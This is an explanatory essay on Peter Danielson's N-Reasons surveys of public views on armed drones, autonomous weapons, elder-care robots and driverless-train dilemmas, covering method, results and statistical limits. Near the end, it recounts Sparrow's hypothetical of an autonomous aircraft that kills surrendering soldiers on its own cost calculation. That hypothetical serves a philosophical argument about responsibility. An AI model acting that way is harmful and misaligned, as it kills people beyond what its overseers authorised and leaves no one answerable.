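# Peter Danielson's public surveys on the ethics of military and social robots

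## Danielson's survey method and where it came from, 2006 to 2010

In March 2009, the philosopher Peter Danielson and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia, in Vancouver, put the Robot Ethics Survey online. They asked robotics experts and members of the public nine questions about armed drones, weapons that choose their own targets, robots that look after old people and several stranger cases. Participants answered Yes, No or Neutral and had to support each answer with a reason, either by writing one or by voting for one that somebody else had written. The survey ran on N-Reasons, a platform that Danielson's team had built. In a 2011 paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, Danielson used the survey to argue that a large group can work through the ethics of a new technology quickly and at low cost.

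Danielson came to surveys from computer simulation. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2016), he took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Toronto, taught at York University and moved in 1990 to British Columbia, where he directed the Centre for Applied Ethics for most of the decade after 2002. For his book *Artificial Morality* (1992), he programmed very simple virtual agents with moral strategies and had them play games in which players benefit from cooperating but are tempted to cheat. Later he let the strategies evolve, which produced some results that philosophers in the field had not explored. *Prototyping N-Reasons* (Danielson, 2011) describes how he then left the project of building ethical theory into robots to others and turned to machines that advise people facing ethical decisions.

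### Armed robots before 2009

With a remote-controlled weapon, a distant person decides when to fire. The usual example at the time was the Predator, an uncrewed American aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A remote-controlled weapon may still operate partly by itself. *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) for the US Office of Naval Research, counts the Predator as a robot because it makes some of its own navigation decisions.

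The ethics of both military and social robots was in dispute by 2008, partly because military robots had multiplied so fast. Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011), in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics*, report that the United States had 167 unmanned military systems in 2002 and more than 6,000 by 2008. Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010, and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Most existing systems were semi-autonomous at best, but Lin and colleagues thought the technology for full autonomy was near.

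Lin and colleagues also set out the case for using military robots, which keep soldiers out of danger, do not tire, and feel none of the stress or desire for revenge that leads soldiers to commit war crimes. The objections included the risk of malfunction or hacking, and the problem of responsibility. If an autonomous robot kills someone unlawfully, the blame might fall on the manufacturer, the field commander or even the machine. The philosopher Rob Sparrow had argued in 2007 that using such weapons is unethical unless someone can answer for what they do. Lin and colleagues also worried that a country with fewer of its own lives at stake will go to war more readily. This last objection also applies to robots that are not autonomous, such as a Predator with a human operator.

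### What an ordinary poll could find out

Moshkina and Arkin, at Georgia Tech, had already tried to measure opinion on these weapons for the US Army Research Office. Their online survey, reported in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, closed in October 2007 and yielded 430 usable responses. They compared four groups: people with experience of robotics research (234), the military (127) or policymaking (69), and members of the general public with none of this experience (116). The first three groups overlap.

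Each participant said how far they agreed with using a human soldier, a robot serving as an "extension" of a soldier, and an autonomous robot, first in six military roles and then in four kinds of warfare. A soldier controls the "extension" robot, so it corresponds to a remote-controlled weapon. The warfare question explicitly mentioned taking human life. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

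| | Human soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average over four kinds of warfare | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Both averages of acceptance fall by about 12 points when a robot under human control replaces the soldier, and by another 22 or 23 when the robot makes its own decisions. The general public was the most reluctant. Averaged over the roles, 43% of them accepted an autonomous robot, compared with 62% of the policymakers.

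Moshkina and Arkin also asked who would be responsible for a lethal mistake. When a soldier controlled the robot, 89% of respondents held that soldier significantly or very significantly responsible, and about 40% said the same of the robot's designer. When the robot was autonomous, with no soldier in control, 77% held senior military authorities responsible and 71% the designer. The share who blamed the robot itself was 41%, up from 18% when a soldier was in control. About 69% thought that robots would make wars easier to start.

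The participants were volunteers, many of whom heard about the survey through robotics newsletters and conferences, and 89% were men, so these percentages do not estimate public opinion in any country. Moshkina and Arkin treated most of their results as descriptive for this reason. The comparison between the soldier and the two robots is more reliable because the same people rated all three.

The survey mostly could not establish why people answered as they did. Moshkina and Arkin noticed that respondents viewed autonomous robots favorably for reconnaissance and unfavorably for crowd control, and suggested that people dislike robots in roles where force might reach civilians. This is plausible, but it is their guess. Participants could explain themselves freely only in an open-ended question at the end. Somebody who rejects an autonomous robot for crowd control may expect it to malfunction,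 may think that nobody will answer for the deaths, or may believe that no machine should ever decide to kill. Better engineering would meet the first objection but not the last. Moon and colleagues make the same complaint about conventional surveys of robot ethics in general, which they say give no insight into people's reasons or into which considerations take priority.

### NERD and the trouble with expert advice

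Danielson's group had been working on this problem in another field, genomics, which most people had never had to think about. Their survey platform was called NERD, short for Norms Evolving in Response to Dilemmas. *A Web-based Instrument to Model Social Norms* (Ahmad, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) describes its design and the first survey, which opened in July 2004. The survey's twelve questions followed a fictional version of events in Cyprus, where doctors and officials had spent forty years dealing with β-thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. The story ran from medical research through genetic screening to abortion and the testing of embryos. Each page stated some facts, asked a question and offered answers from Strong Yes to Strong No, with an optional box for comments.

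The survey's distinctive feature was a row of five fictional advisors. Participants could click on "Dr. Getwell" for medical information, "Rt. Hon. Funds" for public policy and costs, or "Prof. Considerate" for ethical and religious views, while a Yes Advocate and a No Advocate gave everyday arguments for each side. Participants could therefore inform themselves before answering, as they might at a public meeting, but far more cheaply. The survey drew 1,042 visitors in five months and cost about $8,000. Only 408 consented to the use of their answers, so each usable participant cost $19.60. A single focus group of about a dozen people could cost from $1,500 to over $7,000.

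The research team had written the advisors' words, with help from outside experts. Participants looking for arguments found the ones the experts had thought of, in the experts' phrasing, which could steer their answers. Survey researchers call this a framing effect. Ahmad and colleagues conceded that "it is impossible to ask neutral questions and provide neutral advice." At the top of each page, participants read what the government in the story had decided about the previous question. Ahmad and colleagues reported that this decision was nearly always close to the answer most participants had just given. The one clear exception was a rule requiring couples to accept genetic screening and counselling before they could marry, which 62% strongly opposed. The storyline may have been leading participants, or the scripted government may simply have made popular choices. To find out, the team was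 preparing a version with the government's decisions reversed.

Ahmad and colleagues saw framing as more than a defect. They hypothesized that moral norms about biotechnology are social, and that people who respond to framing are responding to a social influence. *NERD and Norms* (Danielson, Mesoudi and Stanev, 2008) likewise presents the platform as a place to run experiments on how participants influence one another and revise their choices. But if the public's arguments come from the researchers, that is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the public thinks.

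The obvious remedy was to let participants write the advice, which Ahmad and colleagues already planned to try, but the team worried that people would not bother. When comments were optional, almost one answer in four included one, which surprised the team. The team then tested making reasons compulsory, and Moon and colleagues report that this did not reduce participation as they had expected. That result made N-Reasons practical, because a survey no longer needs advisors if its participants will supply reasons when required.

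### How N-Reasons works

A question page opens with a short description of a robot, which usually gives everyone the same basic facts. For the question about the Predator, participants read a paragraph on the aircraft, looked at photographs of it and its control station, and then said whether it should carry lethal weapons in combat. The page also lists reasons that earlier participants wrote, ranked by popularity, with the number of votes for each. A participant chooses Yes, Neutral or No and then must write a new reason, select one or more existing ones, or do both.

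Each participant has one vote. Anyone who selects several reasons divides that vote among them. Suppose that four people answer the Predator question:

- Ana votes Yes and writes that a human being still decides when to fire.
- Ben votes Yes and writes that the aircraft keeps pilots safe.
- Chen agrees with both of them and selects both reasons, so each receives half of Chen's vote.
- Dana votes No and writes that killing is wrong.

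The page now shows 1.5 votes for Ana's reason, 1.5 for Ben's and 1 for Dana's. That is four votes, one per person, so selecting many reasons doesn't give anyone extra weight.

Participants could split a vote among several reasons, so a reason's score does not show how many people selected it. In *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*, Danielson (2015) reports a reason that reads, in full, "Yes [because] 1 < 5", with a score of 7.5/15. It answers a question about a driverless train that will kill either one person or five. The 15 is the size of the whole class, including those who voted Neutral or No, and the 7.5 is the sum of the votes and shares of votes that the reason received. At least eight people must have selected it, since nobody could give it more than one vote, but all 15 could have selected it if each gave it half a vote. Participants could apparently also divide a vote between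 different answers. Danielson's totals for a later question about a driverless car include 15.5 for Neutral and 4.5 for No, and half votes like these appear only if someone selected reasons for more than one answer.

Finally, N-Reasons divides participants into groups, with a mean size of 53 in the robot surveys, and each person sees only the reasons and votes of their own group. This keeps the page readable. A typical participant sees four to six ranked reasons, where an open comment section might have had twenty to forty in no order. Grouping also makes results harder to compare, because a reason that receives half the votes in one group may never have appeared in another. Danielson therefore identifies the leading reasons within each group and does not use vote counts to rank reasons across groups.

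Voting also reduces the researchers' work. On the train question, 826 participants produced only 112 reasons that anyone other than the person who wrote them voted for. Danielson calls this an order-of-magnitude reduction, though it is closer to sevenfold. *Experimental Platform for Improving Virtual and Face-to-Face Ethical Decision-Making* (Danielson 2012) reports a similar reduction for a platform that had by then also handled personalized genomics, stem cells and animal welfare. Much of the reduction comes from what the team called saturation, the point at which newcomers almost always vote for existing reasons.

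### The platform as an ethics machine

The ideal behind N-Reasons is reflective equilibrium, which philosophers associate with John Rawls. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, describes it as a method for one person, who revises their intuitions about cases, the principles that would systematize those intuitions, and their other beliefs in light of one another until all are consistent. With N-Reasons, Danielson aimed for a group version, in which each participant answers in light of everyone else's answers and reasons. In a large population nobody could read all of those, so N-Reasons uses ranking and small groups.

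It is unclear how close the platform can get to this. People must agree with each other as well as be consistent in their own views, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, found it surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a few equilibria even when each member was guaranteed to reach one. N-Reasons gets many people to endorse the same text, but their votes are weak evidence of reflection, because the platform records the same vote whether a participant weighed every reason on the page or just clicked on the top one.

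In a 2010 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Danielson described N-Reasons as a working machine for making ethical decisions, and claimed that participants make better decisions with it than with the team's earlier surveys. The software collects people's reasons, counts votes and shows the results to the next person. It contains no moral theory and does not work out what is right, so the participants make the decisions. Danielson had no independent list of correct answers about armed drones, so the improvement he claimed is in how people reach their decisions.

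One of Danielson's three grounds for the method is that participants' decisions are social and backed by reasons. Participants answer after seeing what others think, and each leaves a reason that others can adopt or criticize. This seems accurate as a description, and it is a real improvement over NERD, where comments were optional.

N-Reasons also rests on weaker premises, because participants supply all the arguments and no outside expertise is needed to get started. This removes the expert advisors, but Ahmad and colleagues had said that questions frame answers too, and Danielson's team still wrote the questions and descriptions and chose the pictures. The first participants in a group also do some of what the experts used to do, since everyone after them reads what they wrote. Some of the framing has therefore moved from the researchers to the early participants, and how much this matters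 depends on whether different groups end up with similar reasons.

Danielson also argues that the team can test the design by experiment and improve it. They can randomly assign participants to groups, change one feature for one group and compare the results. NERD had already done this by showing half of its participants how others had answered. Those participants gave more Strong Yes answers, while the other half consulted the advisors more often and wrote more comments. Such a comparison is informative even among volunteers, because they are assigned to the versions at random. When the robot survey opened, the team also randomly assigned the invited experts to one of two groups, one for experts only and one that would later admit the public.

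## The 2011 paper and the survey behind it

Danielson wrote *Engaging the Public in the Ethics of Robots for War and Peace* for *Robotics* (2011), a special issue of *Philosophy & Technology* guest-edited by the philosopher John Sullins. In its *Call For Papers* (2010), the journal described military robots and robots used as companions and helpers in the home as especially interesting to philosophers. It asked authors to suggest ways forward as well as criticize. Other contributors wrote about whether using unmanned aircraft in war is morally right, or about robot carers and the ethical ideal of care, while Danielson wrote about how to bring the public into these arguments.

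Danielson starts by observing that new technologies strain existing moral norms, which attracts public interest and controversy. He sees this interest as useful because people who already care about armed drones or robot nurses will take a survey about them, and the survey can get them to think through the ethics.

N-Reasons was meant to deal with three problems in public participation. The first is cost. The second is the difficulty of reaching a reflective equilibrium in a group too large for its members to read everyone else's views. The third is reliability, or whether the same process would give roughly the same result with different people.

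Cost is a strong argument for these surveys. At the prices Ahmad and colleagues reported, hearing from 300 people would cost about $6,000 with NERD and at least $37,500 with focus groups. But N-Reasons is cheap because interested people choose to take part, and they may think about robots differently from other people.

Danielson's results came from more than 400 people in five separate groups. They distinguished sharply between lethal military robots and peaceful ones in both their answers and their reasons, which were very consistent from group to group. Danielson offers this consistency as evidence of reliability.

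Moon and colleagues, including Danielson, published detailed figures for the first two runs of the same survey, which had about 300 participants in three groups. The survey stayed open after that and, according to Danielson (2015), had reached 500 people in six groups by August 2011. Those 300 participants are therefore presumably a large part of the 400 in his 2011 paper.

### Recruitment and groups

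The team recruited in three stages. It first invited academics in roboethics, philosophy and robotics through their fields' email lists, and randomly assigned each of them to an expert-only group or a group that would later become mixed. It then closed the expert-only group, invited the wider public through blogs, Facebook groups, general mailing lists and the team's other online surveys, and randomly assigned these newcomers to the mixed group or a new lay-only group. Finally, it closed the mixed group and kept the lay-only group open until the two were about the same size.

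The team therefore classed anyone who answered the early call as an "expert", assuming that most experts had taken part by the time the lay-only group opened. A roboticist who heard about the survey late, on Facebook, would have counted as a member of the public.

Lay people in the mixed group arrived after the experts and could read what the experts had written, while lay people who arrived at the same time but were assigned to the lay-only group could not. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the two sets of lay people's answers would show that the experts' reasons had influenced people.

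Moon and colleagues saw no distinct differences between the three groups and found most of the popular reasons in all of them. This is only a rough check, because their percentages combine all three groups, and the mixed group's votes combine those of experts and lay people. Comparing the expert-only group with the lay-only group is less informative about influence, because those groups contained different kinds of people.

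Everyone saw the nine questions in the same order. The first question drew 300 answers, the second 299 and the third 298. Danielson later gave the sizes of the three groups as 53, 115 and 99. That total of 267 probably includes only people who finished the survey. If so, only about one in nine dropped out, even though every answer required a reason.

### Saturation

Danielson hopes that a large group can take account of everybody's views, but this depends on people not having too many different things to say. Moon and colleagues plotted the number of reasons in the expert-only group. New reasons became rarer as votes accumulated, until the total leveled off. All three groups reached this saturation point.

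The votes were also concentrated on a few reasons. On each of the three questions that Moon and colleagues analyzed in detail, the two most popular reasons for each answer together received more than 70% of that answer's votes in each group. A participant who read only the top two reasons for Yes, No and Neutral would have seen the reasons behind most of the group's votes, which makes Danielson's claim about feasibility plausible.

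A saturated group has not necessarily found every reason. Moon and colleagues concede this and say only that the participants judged the set to be sufficient. Even that claim may be too strong, because voting for a reason takes a click while writing one takes some effort. People whose views differ slightly from those on the page may settle for the closest match, and the list would then stop growing before they had given all their reasons.

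Saturation also depends on who is in the group, so a list can be complete for 50 roboticists and philosophers but lack something that other people would say. The expert-only group reached saturation without anyone suggesting that work on autonomous weapons might lead to useful civilian technology. People in the lay-only group did give this reason, and it accounted for about a quarter of the small Yes vote on autonomous weapons.

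### The answers to the nine questions

The survey began with the two questions about armed Predators, followed by questions about robots in elder care. Participants read about a Japanese machine that bathes people, a therapeutic robot animal named Paro, a human-like robot that lifts patients, and a device that monitors residents in their bedrooms. The last three questions were about a driverless train, remote-controlled rats, and a mine-clearing robot that loses parts of itself as it works. The table gives the results from Moon and colleagues, rounded to whole percentages.

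| Question, in the order of the survey | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm remote-controlled Predators with lethal weapons in combat? | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| Develop fully autonomous, lethally armed Predators? | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Let robots replace humans for some tasks in the physical care of the old? | 66% | 7% | 26% |
| Use Paro as therapy for small children and seniors? | 79% | 8% | 13% |
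| Build elder-care robots in human form? | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| Use robots to watch over the old? | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Should a driverless train turn onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five? | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Ever use remote-controlled animals in place of hardware robots? | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| Use robots to clear mines when this mutilates or destroys them? | 94% | 1% | 5% |

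These figures, mainly those in the No column, support the contrast Danielson drew in 2011. More than half of the participants rejected each armed aircraft, while no more than 29% rejected any of the robots for care, therapy, watching or mine clearing. The two groups differ less clearly in the Yes column, where elder-care robots in human form got 39% and armed remote-controlled Predators got 35%.

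People seem to have objected to killing rather than to the military. Clearing mines is a job armies do, and it was the most popular use of robots in the survey, opposed by only 1% of respondents, probably two people.

Participants also distinguished between the two lethal weapons. When the Predator no longer needed a human to decide, support fell from 35% to 9% and opposition rose from 53% to 81%. Almost the same people answered both questions, so a change in participants cannot explain the difference. Support fell by 26 points here, while Moshkina and Arkin had found that acceptance fell by 22 or 23 points when control passed from a soldier to the robot, although they used different questions and a different scale.

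Responses to remote-controlled rats don't fit easily into a simple division between war and peace. More participants opposed the rats (61%) than opposed arming a remote-controlled Predator (53%). This may be reasonable, since a rat can suffer and a machine presumably can't. But Danielson also reports that some participants came to the robot survey from the team's survey on animal welfare, which may have made the opposition look stronger than it would be among other people.

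The captions in the 2012 paper overstate three of the results. They say that "the majority" answered Yes to human-like care robots and to watching over the old, and that the majority were Neutral about the train. Each was the most common answer, but the shares were only 39%, 45% and 44%, respectively. This matters because participants were least settled on these questions, with at least 32% choosing Neutral on each. They were much surer that robots should clear mines than that robots should watch over the old.

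### Can people answer independently when they see the votes?

Respondents in an ordinary poll don't see each other's answers, so each answer is a separate piece of evidence. N-Reasons deliberately shows participants the earlier votes, and Danielson acknowledges that their decisions "are not independent." The first people to answer may therefore influence their group's result.

Survey statisticians have a standard way to estimate what this costs, known as the design effect:

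design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people in each group, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike answers are within a group than between groups. If ρ is 0, answers within a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, everybody in a group gives the same answer. Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would provide the same information.

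With three groups of 100 people and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95, so the 300 participants give about as much precision as 50 independent ones. The value of ρ is assumed for illustration, not estimated from the survey. The table shows how this design effect changes the usual 95% margin of error for the two weapons questions.

| | 300 independent answers | About 50 independent answers |
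|---|---|---|
| 81% against developing autonomous armed Predators | ±4 points | ±11 points |
| 53% against arming remote-controlled Predators | ±6 points | ±14 points |

With the wider margin, the low end of the range for opposition to autonomous weapons is 70%, still a clear majority. The share of people like these who oppose armed remote-controlled drones could be anywhere from 39% to 67%, so the survey does not establish a majority against them. Even 300 independent answers would not have been enough, because the range would still have started at 47%.

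The results depend a good deal on the assumed value of ρ, which reflects how strongly participants influenced each other. With ρ at 0.01, the survey would be equivalent to about 150 independent answers, and with ρ at 1, to three.

Danielson's comparison between groups is a sensible way to find out whether early participants steered the votes, because people in one group cannot see another group's votes. If they did, the groups' votes should differ, but on autonomous weapons they did not differ much. In each of the three groups in the 2012 paper, the most popular reason was a reason for voting No that called for a human to make the decision or be accountable for it. Calculated from Danielson's group sizes, its share of the vote was 55% in the expert-only group, 50% in the mixed group and 55% in the lay-only group.

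If ρ had been 0.05, influence within groups would typically have moved each of these shares about 11 points from the average, but all three were within 3 points of it. Three groups are too few to be conclusive, and these are votes for particular reasons rather than for No as a whole. Still, the assumed value looks too high for this question, and the evidence favors Danielson.

The groups differed more on the remote-controlled Predator. The most popular reason in both the expert-only group and the mixed group was a reason for No. In the lay-only group it was a reason for Yes, which received 29 votes, compared with 20 for the leading reason for No. Lay people may see these weapons differently from experts, or someone in the lay-only group may have written a good argument early on. The vote counts fit both explanations. The groups seem to have been most consistent where opinion was already lopsided,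 and consistency is least important to a survey in those cases.

In a 2012 conference abstract, Danielson claimed more broadly that N-Reasons produces consistent decisions in several fields, including genomics and animal welfare, but his later work contains a clear exception. When he asked university classes about responsibility for a death involving a driverless car, all 21 students in one class voted Yes and all 20 in another voted No. Danielson comments that small groups can "pile on to one reason" without producing competing ones. Students in the same class also share a course and a teacher, so seeing each other's votes may not fully explain their agreement. The groups in the first robot survey were larger, which gave rival reasons more chance to appear, but participants could pile on in the same way.

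### Who chose to answer

None of these calculations correct for self-selection. Recruiting a hundred more groups through the same mailing lists and Facebook pages would have shrunk the margins of error almost to nothing, but the results would still have described the sort of people who answer robot surveys. Random assignment doesn't correct for it either. It makes the groups similar to each other, so their agreement shows that the process is repeatable with such volunteers, but not what other people would say.

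Danielson reports that the first version of the survey attracted more men than women, mostly from Canada and the United States, and that about half of the volunteers were between 19 and 29. He says that his surveys are not representative samples. Moon and colleagues note that their survey reached only English speakers with internet access, and that older people and other cultures might contribute new reasons. Yet they conclude that their results reflect "current public opinion worldwide," a claim their recruitment does not support.

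Moon and colleagues argue that volunteers should be taken seriously, since people who give up their time presumably have some interest of their own in the questions. They therefore counted every answer equally and did not assume that any part of the population was better qualified to respond. On the bathing robot, they point out that old people, nurses, relatives and administrators all have a stake in the answer. That is a fair reason to hear from all of them, but it doesn't show how old people themselves would have voted. Two-thirds of the participants were willing to let robots take over some of the physical care of old people, and about half of the participants were under 30.

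## The reasons participants gave and whom they blamed, 2012 to 2015

Many of the participants' reasons that remained after voting made the same point in different words. Moon and colleagues gave them to three coders, with backgrounds in philosophy, English and engineering, who worked separately and did not know which group a reason came from. The coders started without fixed categories. Each identified the main ideas and grouped similar reasons, putting a reason that contained two ideas into two categories. One coder then merged the three sets of categories and resolved disagreements by asking what a category meant or going with the majority.

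The coders could not see which answers came from experts and which from lay people, so their expectations about the two groups could not influence the sorting. The merging is less reliable because it depended on one person's judgment, as Moon and colleagues acknowledge. They do not report how often the coders agreed. The table shows the most common ideas behind the Yes and No answers to the three questions they analyzed.

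| | Ideas behind Yes | Ideas behind No |
|---|---|---|
| Arm remote-controlled Predators? | A human still decides (31%); effective (22%); keeps soldiers safe (17%) | Distance cuts the operator off morally (33%); killing is wrong (22%); distrust of the technology (20%) |
| Develop autonomous armed Predators? | Effective (44%); civilian uses (26%); spares humans such decisions (19%) | Nobody clearly responsible (32%); distrust of the technology (28%); a human should decide (25%) |
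| Use robots for some physical care of the old? | Better care (43%); efficient or practical (43%) | Worse than human care (83%); safety (8%) |

The table's percentages seem to be shares of all the ideas counted under each answer, not shares of people, with a vote for a two-idea reason counting twice. Three popular reasons for rejecting autonomous Predators mention responsibility, and together they received 102 of about 242 No votes, or 42%, well above the 32% in the table. But a vote counted as agreement with every idea in a reason, even if the voter cared about only one.

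### What people said about Predators and bath robots

Supporters and opponents of the remote-controlled Predator drew opposite conclusions from the operator's distance. Opponents thought that someone killing from a safe place would not feel the consequences and would fire too readily. Some supporters thought that a frightened soldier may shoot indiscriminately, while an operator in no danger can assess the situation before firing. This is partly a disagreement about facts, and research on drone crews could help settle it, though the findings would make no difference to people who voted No because they think all killing is wrong.

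A few participants may have misunderstood the question. In the lay-only group, the leading reason for No was that "a human could see mitigating factors that a robot would not" before firing. But a human decides when a remote-controlled Predator fires. The roughly 20 people who supported this reason may have meant that a pilot at the scene sees more than an operator watching a screen, but the wording fits an autonomous weapon better.

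The disagreement over the bath robot was about what good care is. Supporters said that a machine would give old people more privacy and let them live independently for longer. They also mentioned staff shortages and the physical strain on caregivers. Nearly all the opponents said that a robot would do the job worse than a person, because old people need affection and human contact and many already feel isolated. Only about 20 people voted No, but others shared the worry about human contact. The most popular Neutral reason in the lay-only group was that robots should not fully replace human interaction. The leading Yes reason in the mixed group, with 59 votes, was partly that a bath robot would free human aides for work that needs a personal touch. Both sides valued human contact but disagreed about whether old people would get more or less of it with the robot.

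### Does autonomy come first?

Moon and colleagues infer that people weigh the costs and benefits of a robot only once they find its level of autonomy acceptable. Most arguments about the bath robot and the remote-controlled Predator concerned whether the machine would do more good than harm. With the autonomous Predator, many participants argued on principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. An autonomous Predator would keep pilots just as safe and might be just as effective, yet support fell from 35% for the remote-controlled version to 9% for the autonomous one.

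Part of this fall is to be expected, because about 31% of the support for remote-controlled Predators was based on human control, which an autonomous Predator lacks. If only the people who gave that reason had changed their minds, support would have fallen to about 24%. The other 15 points of the fall must have come largely from people whose stated reasons still applied, as the inference predicts.

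But ordinary weighing of harms and benefits could also produce this result. Someone who expects an autonomous Predator to hit the wrong targets can reject it for that large added harm, without holding any principle about autonomy. Distrust of the technology made up 28% of the ideas behind No and 45% of those behind Neutral. The most popular reason in the mixed group was that machines "cannot (yet)" make moral choices or be accountable for their mistakes, and the "yet" suggests that some of its supporters might accept a better machine.

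Principles and consequences are also hard to separate in the answers. The leading reason in the lay-only group, with 54 votes, was that a human should always decide when life is at stake "in order to eliminate or reduce human loss." The coders classed this as a principle about human decisions, but it ends with a claim about saving lives. People also appealed to principle about the remote-controlled Predator when they said that killing is wrong. The survey shows that autonomy over killing matters a great deal to people, but not that they consider it before anything else. Researchers could test this by describing an autonomous Predator that makes fewer mistakes than human crews and seeing how many people still reject it.

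### The train that should have stopped

The survey's question about the driverless train is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a human bystander usually decides whether to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Danielson's team had given the question little attention in earlier papers because many participants seemed to be protesting against it. Danielson returned to it in his 2015 paper with answers from 826 people, some from the original public survey and some from university classes. Of their votes, 37% were for diverting the train, 37% were Neutral and 26% were against. The legal scholar John Mikhail had reported that 90% would divert the trolley when the decision was a human bystander's.

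The gap is smaller than it looks, because participants in the robot survey could choose Neutral. Excluding Neutral votes, 59% were for diverting the train. Many of the others denied that anyone had to die, rather than rejecting the sacrifice of one person for five. In one class, 18.4 of 22 votes went to a Neutral reason that ended with the claim that the robot should stop the train. In another group, 30 of 118 votes went to a No reason that any competent engineer would design the train to stop in an emergency. Danielson calls this wishful thinking, since a heavy train at high speed cannot simply stop. He concludes that counting Yes and No votes doesn't show how many people care most about outcomes and how many care most about a rule against killing.

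Later experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a machine driver makes people less willing to divert the train. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults one of four versions of a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless somebody diverts it toward one. Of those who read about a human repairman, 71.1% said it was permissible for him to divert the train, and the same percentage of those who read about a repair robot said it was permissible for the robot. The percentage fell to 61.8% when the story mentioned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Participants in the N-Reasons survey often wrote about engineers and programming, so something similar may have happened there, but a drop of nine points is much smaller than the difference between 37% and 90%.

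Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, likewise found no difference between a human and a robot when they asked 199 people whether diverting such a train was wrong. They report that in an earlier experiment with a slightly different story, 49% thought it was wrong for a human to divert the train and only 13% for a robot. The contrast with Mikhail's figure suggests the opposite.

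### Blaming the people on the track

Some participants blamed the potential victims. One reason for answering No, which received 33.8 of the 90 votes in its group, was that the five people "deserved to die for walking on the track." A reason for answering Yes, from another group, was that all six people were foolish to be there, so the train should kill as few as possible. Danielson quotes three reasons of this kind, which together received about 82 votes, or one in ten of those cast on the question.

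The distinction between innocent and guilty victims also appears in more formal research, which is a reason not to dismiss these answers as jokes or protests. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments in which participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident.

To test whether participants blamed the victims because a machine was involved, Danielson compared these answers with a survey by Erik Thulin, a student in his group. Thulin had used N-Reasons to put the ordinary trolley problem, with a human bystander, to 73 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people for small online tasks. Of these, 36 backed the same reason for diverting the trolley, that the bystander could also shout a warning to the person on the side track. People therefore look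 for ways out of the dilemma even when no machine is involved, but nobody in Thulin's survey blamed the victims.

Danielson calls his comparisons between surveys the most tentative results in the paper. Thulin's other questions were about experimental philosophy, while the train question came in a survey about robots, and the participants came from different places. The 73 people also apparently formed a single group, while the three victim-blaming reasons Danielson quotes came from three of the 19 groups in the robot survey. In N-Reasons, an idea may catch on only if someone happens to write it early, so the absence of victim-blaming from one group is weak evidence that a human bystander prevents it.

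Software engineers who heard about these results suggested giving participants a more suitable person to blame. Danielson therefore wrote a new question about responsibility for an accidental death caused by a driverless car, and 92 students in five classes answered it. Only 38 votes (41%) were for Yes, meaning that a human was responsible, while 24.5 were for Neutral and 29.5 for No. These totals do not support Danielson's statement that "most participants find some human to blame." All but one of the Yes votes came from two classes. In one, all 21 students backed a reason that blamed the parents, the child or the car's maker, depending on the circumstances. In the other, 16 of 20 backed a reason that blamed the parents or guardians for not supervising a toddler closely enough.

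As Danielson notes, many students skipped the question, and the mention of responsibility may have prompted the others to look for someone to blame. He also had no version with a human driver, and people might well blame a toddler's parents for an accident with an ordinary car.

Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* They told 2,647 people about a crash in which either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car hit another car and injured its driver. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they blamed each party involved. The table gives the average ratings.

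| | Human taxi driver | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Injured driver of the other car | 20.9 | 26.3 |
| Taxi company | 34.8 | 68.4 |
| Driving instructor | 21.1 | – |
| Car's manufacturer | – | 65.7 |
| Car's programmer | – | 70.9 |

Participants blamed the victim more when a machine was driving, so Danielson seems to have noticed a real difference. But it was only about five points, while blame for the company almost doubled. When participants had other plausible targets, such as a company or a programmer, they blamed those far more than the victim.

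People also seem ready to blame a human who shares control with a machine. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which almost 5,000 people blamed human drivers more than semi-automated cars when both had made mistakes.

### Sparrow's argument and Danielson's worry

Danielson connects the victim-blaming to the principle of human responsibility, the view that only humans who can answer for their decisions may make decisions that threaten human life. The survey's leading reasons against autonomous weapons appealed to this principle. Sparrow (2007) gives its best-known philosophical defense in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for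 a war crime, but it is hard to say whom to try when the aircraft does it.

The programmers are poor candidates for blame, because a weapon that learns from experience may do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer is a more natural choice, since an officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that shells will go astray. But if the machine chooses its own targets, the officer doesn't control that choice. Putting the machine on trial would make sense only if punishment could make it suffer in a way that people took seriously, and Sparrow thinks no foreseeable machine could suffer in that way.

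Sparrow holds that in a just war someone must be answerable for each death, and that an army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin." He concludes that using such weapons is unethical unless someone can justly be held responsible for what they do. He accepts that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects armies to give up this safeguard, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can disrupt the link between the weapon and its operator. He also thinks a version of the problem remains if the human who approves an attack relies on an AI system to identify the targets.

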